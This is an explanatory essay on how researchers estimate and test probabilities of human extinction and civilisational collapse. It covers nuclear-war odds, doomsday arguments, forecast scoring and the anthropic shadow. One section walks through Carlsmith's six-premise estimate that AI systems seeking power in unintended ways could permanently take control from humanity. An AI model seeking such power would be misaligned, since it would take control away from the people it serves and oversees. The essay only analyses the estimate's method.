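The number was soon applied to worse events than nuclear war. Gross had ended a lecture in Erlangen that March by putting the "half-life of humanity" at around 35 years, which Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* restated as a 50% chance that the species will be extinct. NDTV reported a possible "existential catastrophe" within about 35 years. Slashdot's headline, *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years*, gave no probability. By July the event was the end of civilisation.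 *Renewed Warning* (2026), a notice from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, gave "our civilization" a half-life of 34 years.

Gross encouraged some of this in the interview when he moved from the chance of nuclear war to humanity's chance of lasting another century, and when he suggested that alien civilisations are silent because they have killed themselves.

To convert the odds of nuclear war into odds of extinction, a forecaster also needs the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone. The XPT superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would cause extinction. If one nuclear war in 50 did, Gross's 2% annual chance of nuclear war would imply a 0.04% annual chance of extinction, and humanity's half-life would be about 1,700 years.

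### A discount rate that became a forecast

The meaning of the Stern Review's 0.1% a year changed more completely, because Nicholas Stern used the figure only to discount future benefits. If every future year counts equally and the years never end, total benefits are infinite under any policy, so an economist cannot compare policies.

A small extinction risk makes the total weight on future benefits finite. If the risk is 0.1% a year, a benefit *t* years from now gets a weight of 0.999^t, the probability that people will still be there to enjoy it. That is about 90% for a benefit a century away and 37% for one a thousand years away. The weights for all future years add up to 1/0.001 = 1,000.

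The number did not have to be an accurate forecast for this purpose, and Stern had a reason to choose a high one. A higher extinction risk raises the discount rate, which reduces the weight given to future climate damage. A case for cutting emissions is therefore more convincing if it holds even at a high rate. This made a high extinction risk the cautious choice for Stern's argument, but it is not a cautious estimate of the probability that humanity will die out.

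A fixed rate also gives odd results over long periods. One contributor to *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* calculated that at a risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, although agriculture is about that old. Anyone who thought there was a 10% chance of the risk soon falling almost to zero would put the odds of lasting that long at about 10%, more than 2,000 times as high.

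Simon Beard, who explained in that discussion why Stern had needed the number, later co-wrote the main review of how researchers estimate such risks, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020). Even that review listed Stern's figure and Rees's as individual judgements of the overall probability of human extinction, which neither man had set out to estimate.

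### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Beard had described Stern's 0.1% as supposedly a background rate, the risk that exists whatever happens to the climate. If most of that risk came from nature, the human past would provide a way to test the figure.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival so far to estimate the highest plausible extinction risk from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has discovered. They assumed a constant extinction rate *μ*, a pattern that fits the fossil record of many groups of species. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so a rate that would have made surviving that long very unlikely is hard to believe.

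To find the rate at which humans would have had only a 10% chance of lasting this long, set e^(−μ × 200,000) = 0.1. Then

μ = ln 10 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

or about 1 in 87,000 a year. Using one in a million instead of 10% gives about 1 in 14,000. An older starting point makes the limit tighter:

| Record of survival | Annual risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
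|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, the upper limits in the top row come to about 0.12% and 0.7%, and the true risk could be far lower. The 10% is the chance that humans would have survived as long as they have if the risk were exactly 1 in 87,000, not the probability that the risk is higher than that.

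If humans had always faced Stern's 0.1% annual risk of extinction, their chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about 1 in 10^87. That rate could be right today only if nearly all of the risk comes from dangers that earlier humans did not face.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with other records. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below the limit of 1 in 14,000 a year. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. But volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur every 17,000 years by one recent estimate, which exceeds the stricter limit of 1 in 87,000, though not the limit of 1 in 14,000. Humans survived an enormous eruption 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities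 in South Africa that thrived before and after it. The researchers also tested whether the record could be misleading because only survivors can examine it, and this changed the limits little in the models they considered plausible.

The calculation works only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen over those 200,000 years, which excludes nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Applying the same formula to the 81-year record for nuclear weapons gives an annual limit of about 2.8%, instead of 1 in 87,000. That limit is too high to be useful, since a 2.8% annual risk would mean a 94% chance of extinction within a century.

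Some natural risks have changed too, because air travel can now spread a disease and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The old limit still helps in judging estimates of these risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

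"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but this conclusion relies on judgement. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, Kennedy's lower figure would make the extinction risk in 1962 more than four times the paper's upper limit for natural causes, 1 in 14,000 a year. Ranking human-made risks higher seems right, since no natural hazard on the paper's list comes close, but the one in a thousand is an illustration, and so in a sense is Kennedy's remark.

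### The doomsday argument

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same 200,000 years to predict how long humanity has left, without considering any particular danger. He assumed that people alive today have no reason to think they live at a special time. If so, the share of human history that has already passed is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1.

There is then a 95% chance that this share, *r*, lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. The future lasts (1 − *r*)/*r* times as long as the past, which is 1/39 as long at *r* = 97.5% and 39 times as long at *r* = 2.5%. For a species 200,000 years old, the 95% interval for its remaining time runs from about 5,100 years to 7.8 million years.

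Gott had first tried the idea on the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited in 1969. His method gives a 50% chance that something will last between a third and three times as long as it already has, which for the Wall meant another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later.

By the same reasoning, the chance that humanity ends within the next *F* years, after a past of *t* years, is F/(t + F). For a hundred years this is 100/200,100, or about 0.05%. But Gott's rule can apply equally well to births. Roughly 100 billion humans have been born so far, and at the present rate another 13 billion will be born this century. The chance that the last human is among them is 13/113, or about 12%. The rule provides no basis for choosing between years and births, and the choice changes the answer more than 200-fold. *Apocalypse Now?* also counted births to arrive at its 0.2% a year.

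The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a version that starts from a person's existing beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion, and gives the smaller total a probability of 1%. This person is about the 100 billionth human born. The probability that a random human would have that place in the birth order is 1 in 200 billion if the total is smaller and 1 in 200 trillion if it is larger, so the observation is 1,000 times as probable if humanity ends early. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 99 by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 99, which raises the probability of the smaller total from 1% to 91%.

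The main objection, which the Dutch philosopher Dennis Dieks raised in 1992, is that this leaves out the evidence of a person's own existence, which is more likely if there are more people. If the larger total has 1,000 times as many humans, the person's existence multiplies its odds by 1,000, which exactly cancels the factor of 1,000 in favor of the smaller total and returns the probability to 1%.

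Bostrom replies with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the two remaining theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. Bostrom thinks this is absurd, and that anyone who cancels the doomsday argument in Dieks's way has to agree with the philosopher. Some defenders of the objection do agree, and the dispute continues.

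There are reasons to doubt the result, though they don't settle whether it is right. Gott's rule assumes that the forecaster knows only the age of the thing in question, but people know much more about humanity, including that it recently built nuclear weapons. The argument also concerns the number of humans, so its result could mean either that humanity goes extinct or that humans evolve into something else. Beard and colleagues rate arguments of this kind very low for rigour, but think they could still supply a starting estimate for someone who then considers the evidence. The starting estimate would strongly affect the final one because there is so little evidence for revising it.

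### Multiplying the steps

An unprecedented disaster has no past cases to count, but some of the steps that would lead to it may have happened separately. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. Martin Hellman, an engineer, estimated the risk of a nuclear war starting from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis by multiplying four probabilities.

Experts can disagree even when they have data on the steps. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute over experiments that alter influenza viruses and might start a pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk by combining the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that containment would then fail. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had done such experiments, used the same model, but his answer differed from theirs by a factor of more than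 ten million.

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI has hardly any data to draw on. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 people will permanently lose control of the world to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith split the event into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

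| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
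| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for the fifth premise is therefore a judgement about a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, not about the world of 2021.

Critics of such chains think they make the final figure too low, a problem Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, so they may give the later ones probabilities that fit today's world. They also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If ten premises each deserve 99% and a cautious forecaster gives each 90%, the product is 35% when it should be 90%. The conclusion could also come true by a route that isn't in the chain.

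Carlsmith accepted the last point, called the product a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, and would have added a percentage point or two. To test for the other biases, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He also rewrote both versions in terms of things going well and got about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He pointed out that a short argument can mislead in the other direction by hiding how many things have to happen.

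The rewritten versions are weak evidence that the 5% is free of bias. Carlsmith chose their numbers after months with the original six, and tried to keep all the versions consistent. He acknowledged that the exercise did little to remove the problem. A better test would give the short and long versions to different people who had seen neither.

The product is also very sensitive to its inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises it from 5% to 12%. When Carlsmith used the lowest and highest values that seemed reasonable for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. A reader who disagrees with the result can find the premise responsible, change it and recalculate, which a bare "5%" doesn't allow.

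### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the calculation is sound. For very small probabilities, this assumption can matter more than anything in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed the point in a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

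P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it does. The formula gives

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The reader's estimate of the risk should be about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of that estimate comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

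One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often scientific work is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

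Particle physics has the best examples because physicists have published extremely small risk estimates for it. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, a study put the chance that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is over a million times the stated risk. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety case did not account for a bias in the evidence, since nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion.

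*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports a more extreme figure from a talk at Oxford, where the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would produce a disastrous black hole. Nobody can be that sure of any argument. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion, the risk would be 10^−13.

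The formula is hard to apply because it requires P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the safety report example, lowering that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the answer from one in a million to two in a billion, and no record could show which is right. Ord and colleagues admit they have very little idea what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider, so the formula is more useful for exposing false precision than for producing a new estimate.

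They also answer the worry that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They argue that because there is no plausible way for a pencil to end the world, holding on to it is as likely to be disastrous as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. Where a danger is plausible, the remedy is to add independent arguments for safety. The main study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider has three: that the black holes would evaporate, that dangerous ones could not shed their electric charge as they would need to, and that the survival of dense stars rules out rapid growth. The danger would be real only if all three failed.

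A small chance of error makes little difference to estimates in the middle of the scale, such as Carlsmith's 5%, but allowing for error lowers very high estimates. Gross's 2% a year implies an 87% chance of nuclear war within a century. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the 2% was baseless, and who would say 30% for the century without it, should say about 59%.

### Comparing the methods

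Beard and colleagues collected 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard, and informally rated ten methods. About 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without a specific model, dataset or analytical argument behind it.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday and similar arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
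| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (similar, but allowing causes to affect each other) | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
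| Giving better forecasters more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method did well on everything. The reviewers recommended more structured discussion among experts, which they thought researchers had neglected. They were more critical of how people use the methods. Forecasters often failed to explain their reasoning or state their uncertainty, even when doing so would have been easy, and researchers kept citing weak estimates when better ones existed. For example, many volcanologists think one widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is too pessimistic.

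Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) praised the review but thought it had left out something important. In his reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, which is on GCRI's website, he stressed that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so researchers cannot derive their probability from past events. He divided the problem into the chance of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and the chance that its effects would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Historical records may help estimate the chance of the initial event, but the severity of its effects depends on how well survivors would cope, which calls for a different kind of research. People who turned Gross's 2% into a forecast of extinction did not account for how survivors would cope.

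Baum also saw in the ratings that easier methods tend to give worse results, so better estimates will generally take more work. He doubted that the work is always worth doing, because many decisions about reducing a risk do not require knowing its probability.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that rigour trades off against ease, but argued that the field was still so far from its best that researchers could easily improve both. Writing down the reasons for a number, for instance, takes almost no effort. They added that whether a probability claim is appropriate depends on its context. Stern's 0.1% was a reasonable way to keep an economic model finite, but it is a poor basis for estimating humanity's chance of surviving the century.

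## Why the final outcome cannot score the forecasts

The outcome in 2100 will not show whether a 1% or a 6% chance of human extinction by that year was a good forecast. Extinction would leave nobody to score it. Even if the forecast were about a disaster that left billions of people alive, the century would be a single trial, and the years that have passed so far would be weak evidence about the rest.

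### No one left to score

jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, put that question to the users of Metaculus, and about 1,800 people had answered by late 2025. The question resolves on 2 January 2100. If the answer is yes, there will be no moderator to enter it and no users to lose points.

This gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Let *p* be the probability of extinction that a forecaster believes and *q* the probability they report. The Brier score would be (1 − q)² after extinction and q² after survival, but only the second can ever count. It comes up with probability 1 − p, so the score to expect is

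(1 − p)q²

This is lowest, at zero, when *q* = 0, whatever the value of *p*. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely does best by reporting 0%, so the Brier score is no longer proper.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a mistaken 0%, but it could only be applied after everyone was dead. Suppose a rule counts only if people survive, and gives a penalty s(q) for a reported catastrophe probability *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* then expects a penalty of (1 − p)s(q). The same *q* minimises this for every *p* below 100%, so we can't infer the belief from the report. A bet paid in advance avoids the problem because money changes hands while people are still alive.

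According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT's data, between 3% and 6% of the answers to each of four extinction questions were exactly zero, and most of the zeros came from superforecasters. The XPT did not reward forecasts for 2100 by their outcome, so these forecasters weren't exploiting this loophole. If the XPT had done so, their forecasts of zero could only have received a perfect score or no score.

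A collapse of civilisation would leave people alive but might not leave anyone running a forecasting website. Suppose the bad outcome counts *w* times as much as the good one in the forecaster's expected score. The best report is then

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The best report equals the forecaster's actual probability when w = 1 and zero when w = 0. A forecaster who agrees with Rees that collapse has a 50% chance, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone would keep score afterwards, should expect the best score from reporting about 9%.

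Smaller disasters usually create the opposite bias. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that the public tends to judge forecasters only after something terrible has happened. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people, for failing to warn the public. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists. If forecasts are scored only when a disaster happens, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)², where p is the true probability and q is the forecast, so forecasters always score best by reporting 100%.

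Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always far too high. The extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large over all the observations, but smaller than the ideal forecaster's on the highest 5%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a similar temptation to predict too many financial crises, because a false alarm does forecasters no harm if nobody checks it, while a correct one makes their reputation.

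Timing can bias forecasts even when someone will eventually score every outcome. A catastrophe in 2050 would immediately settle whether one happens by 2100, but without one the question could stay open until 2100. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that a forecaster who prefers earlier rewards has an incentive to exaggerate the risk. Suppose the forecaster believes a catastrophe has a 10% chance, expects any catastrophe to come fifty years before the deadline, and discounts rewards by 3% a year. A score received after a catastrophe then counts about 4.4 times as much as one received at the deadline, and the formula above gives a best report of about 33%.

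Hoga and Lehmann found signs of this on Metaculus. Events that forecasters had given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time when the question had a fixed date, as with an election, but only 17.1% of the time when the event could come at any time before the deadline. The pattern held after they adjusted for question topic and compared each forecaster's answers with that person's other answers.

In late 2025, the Metaculus forecast was a 33% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100. The XPT's medians were 9% and 20%. Impatience might explain part of the difference, but the forecasts also came from different people at different times.

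### One century is one trial

If nobody games the score and humanity reaches 2100, the XPT's superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 1%, would get a Brier score of 0.0001. The experts, who put it at 6%, would get 0.0036. Lower scores are better, so the superforecasters would win. But this could easily happen even if the experts were exactly right, because a 6% risk leaves a 94% chance of survival.

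The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one forecast over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first forecast divided by its probability under the second. The first forecast gives survival a probability of 99% and the second gives it 94%, so the ratio is 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05. A reader who began with even odds between the two groups should move to about 51:49.

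How many centuries would it take to do better? Likelihood ratios from independent trials multiply, so their logarithms add. If the true probability is *a* and the rival forecast is *b*, the average logarithm gained per trial is

D = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Relative entropy, D, is the average evidence that one century's outcome gives for the correct forecast over a rival, measured as the natural log of the likelihood ratio. If the correct chance of catastrophe per century is 6% and the rival forecast is 1%, D is about 0.059. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, needs a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, and the expected total reaches that after about 51 centuries. If 1% is correct and the rival is 6%, D is about 0.033, and it takes about 90 centuries.

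| Rival forecasts for each century | Centuries needed if the higher is right | Centuries needed if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 1% | 2 | 5 |
| 20% and 9% (XPT, global catastrophe) | 53 | 66 |
| 6% and 1% (XPT, extinction) | 51 | 90 |
| 1% and one in a million | 36 | 298 |

At these numbers the evidence reaches 20 to 1 only on average, so the test could still give the wrong result by chance. If the true risk were 6% per century, there would be about a 4% chance of no event in 51 centuries, and that record would favour the wrong forecast by 14 to 1.

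Testing century-scale odds of a global catastrophe against outcomes is possible in principle, but it would take longer than all of written history. The risk would also have to stay the same throughout, whereas population and weapons have changed from century to century. Extinction odds could not be tested this way however long we waited, because the first extinction would end the series, so the test would need fifty or more separate copies of humanity.

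Two weather forecasters who disagreed this much about daily rain could collect that many trials in two or three months.

### How much the quiet years count

Civilisation has survived since Rees gave his odds in 2003. It seems natural to hold this against the forecast, but it counts for little.

If "fifty-fifty" by 2100 means a constant annual risk over 97 years, the chance of reaching 2026 was

0.5^(23/97) ≈ 85%

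Someone who in 2003 put the chance of the same collapse at 1% would have given civilisation a 99.8% chance of surviving until now. Survival so far therefore favours that forecast over Rees's by a likelihood ratio of about 1.18. A reader who began with even odds between the two should now give Rees's forecast about 46% and the other 54%. If civilisation survives to 2100, the ratio will still be only 1.98, whereas a collapse would favour Rees by 50 to 1.

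The evidence is weaker still if the danger grows. Suppose the annual risk rises steadily from zero in 2003, as it might if the danger depended on a technology that is spreading. The chance of reaching 2026 is then 96%, and the even odds move only to 49:51. If a forecaster puts all the danger after 2050, reaching 2026 safely is no evidence against the forecast. The early years can be used to score a forecast only if the forecaster says how the risk is distributed over the century, and Rees's sentence doesn't include that.

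Small differences in annual risk are just as hard to detect. Each year without a nuclear war is 0.99/0.98 times as probable at an annual risk of 1% as at Gross's 2%, so evidence of 10 to 1 for the lower figure needs

ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 227 quiet years

The 81 years since 1945 give a ratio of about 2.3 to 1 against Gross. Even this overstates the evidence against him, because he said the danger had increased since the Cold War. The 35 years since the Soviet Union broke up give only 1.4 to 1, and the most recent few years, which worry him most, give almost no evidence.

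### The anthropic shadow

Humanity's 200,000-year record is long enough to provide some evidence about natural dangers. But some researchers doubt that survivors can rely on such a record without adjustment, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the argument its name and a simple model. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in each million-year period, and a 10% chance that humans would survive one. Out of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have no eruption in a given period, and humans would survive on 5 of the other 50. Of the 55 planets that still have people, only 5, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption from that period in their geological record. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

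If *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the record understates the danger by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor depends heavily on *Q*, the chance that people survive. With *P* at 50%, the factor is 1.06 when *Q* is 90%, 5.5 when *Q* is 10%, and 50.5 when *Q* is 1%. If nobody could survive, the factor is infinite, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the record then provides no basis for confidence.

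They applied this to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares, where estimates rely on traces left on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the bias. For example, astronomers can count asteroids directly, and the count doesn't depend on which ones have already hit Earth. Most human-made dangers are too new to have a long record.

Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already tried to avoid the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which considers events that could sterilise whole regions of space. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before the destruction arrived. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they derived an upper limit on the events' frequency that doesn't treat our survival as evidence. Ćirković and colleagues report the limit as less than one such event in a billion years.

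A popular version of the argument is about nuclear weapons. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a blog post that disputes it, gives this summary: even if the Cold War had killed everyone in 99% of possible worlds, people alive now would still find themselves in one where it hadn't. On this view, surviving the Cold War is no evidence that it was safe.

This disagreement can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the Cold War had either a 10% or a 90% chance of killing everyone, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. Survival is nine times as probable if the chance was 10%, so ordinary reasoning raises the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to 90%, while the shadow argument leaves it at 50%.

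In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) rejects the argument. Thomas accepts that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but points out that survival is also evidence of a low rate and that the two effects cancel.

In the volcano example, suppose the survivors' record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, and they want to compare an eruption risk of 1 in 2 per period with a risk of 1 in 11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times as probable under the lower risk. Given that they survived, finding one eruption is 3.9 times as probable under the higher risk, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. One head in 11 coin tosses favours a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by exactly the same ratio, even though the tosses don't affect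 anyone's survival.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen humans die out, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect its evidence, and it would estimate the rate of eruptions from how often they had occurred. A human with the same geological data knows the same facts about Earth. It would be strange if the two had to reach different estimates merely because one is human.

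For the same reason, Thomas thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to correct their limits on natural extinction for this bias. In their model, the full evidence gives the same limits with or without the supposed correction.

The remaining dispute is about what people may infer from their own existence, as in the doomsday argument. Thomas assumes that someone whose existence depends on a chance event should reason about that event as they would about a coin toss, and acknowledges that this is controversial. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* defends the other side, arguing that if there are many worlds, some will avoid nuclear catastrophe even when the risk is high, so the survival of this one doesn't show that the risk was low. But many worlds only explain why some world survives. A high risk still makes any particular world, including this one, less likely to survive. Thomas's position seems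 stronger, and the long human record remains good evidence about natural hazards.

For disasters that most people would survive, it hardly matters who is right. The XPT superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons imply about a 98% chance that humanity would survive a nuclear catastrophe. Given that figure and their 4% chance of such a catastrophe, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives a correction factor of about 1.02.

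### Warnings that change the risk

People who publish catastrophe odds often hope to make the catastrophe less likely. Suppose a scientist correctly puts the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 20%, governments respond, and the chance falls to 5%. The century will probably pass without a catastrophe. The scientist's Brier score will then be 0.04, which is worse than the 0.0001 of a rival who dismissed the danger and said 1%, even though the scientist was right about the original risk and did more good.

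The scoring rule also gives the scientist an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the risk is 20% with no warning, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers it by half a point. A forecast of about 13.3% would be accurate, because it would lower the risk to 13.3%. But publishing 22.5% would lower the risk to 8.75% and give a better expected Brier score, 0.099 instead of 0.116 (lower is better). The lower risk makes the outcome easier to predict, which improves the expected score by more than the forecast's error worsens it.

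*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) examines which scoring rules still reward honesty when a forecast affects its own outcome. The usual proof that a rule is proper assumes that the forecast has no such effect. The paper's model includes an audit, which is more likely to catch forecasters the further their report is from their real belief. That might work for a company's sales forecasts, where an auditor could examine the data behind them, but it is hard to see how anyone could audit a personal judgement about the end of civilisation.

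Some forecasters avoid the difficulty by giving the probability of a disaster if nobody takes new action. This is a different forecast, and usually a higher one. Ord's one in six allows for future efforts to reduce the risks. A forecaster who thought those efforts would halve the risk could agree with Ord and still put the chance without them at about one in three. Someone who missed the condition would wrongly think the two forecasters disagreed.

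A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition holds, so a forecast of what will happen if governments do nothing cannot be scored once they act. Simple physical dangers can be exceptions. If engineers deflect an asteroid, astronomers can still calculate from its old orbit whether it would have hit, but nobody can calculate whether a war would have broken out without diplomacy.

For some risks, even the condition "no action" is unclear. A reader who commented on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* noted that it has a fairly clear meaning for asteroids and climate change, but not for AI. Companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no obvious line between ordinary development and extra effort to reduce the risk.

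### What outcomes can still score

Shortly before the XPT, its organisers described existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). Feedback is faster for smaller disasters that leave people alive to record them, such as epidemics, wars and large industrial accidents. A forecaster can answer many questions about these, each with a deadline a year or two away.

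The calculation for centuries applies to these questions too. If one group keeps giving 6% to events that another group gives 1%, and one of them is right, between 51 and 90 independent questions should usually be enough to tell which. But independent questions are hard to find, and sixty questions about the consequences of one war are closer to a single trial than to sixty.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is much more pessimistic about testing small probabilities. In its thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. The better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of scoring better. The essay concludes that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

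But those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern such unlikely events, so a test of only those events would need about 1,000 questions. That would be a lot of work but possible, though the result would still depend heavily on chance because only about five of the events would happen.

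A good score on such questions would show that a forecaster can judge unlikely disasters of the kind in the test. Applying that result to extinction requires extrapolation, and even very good data cannot guarantee that the extrapolation is sound. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives the example of a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about fifty years. Attacks became rarer by a predictable amount as the number of deaths rose. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction within fifty years.

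titotal advises readers not to take this number seriously. The attacks on record cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the calculation extends the pattern across another seven. If the line curved down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed considerably during the fifty years, and future weapons could change it again. Forecasters could use the pattern to predict how many attacks will kill more than a hundred people in the next decade, and the decade would show whether they were right. It would not show whether the pattern holds for an attack a million times as deadly.

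## Public figures' dated warnings that have come due

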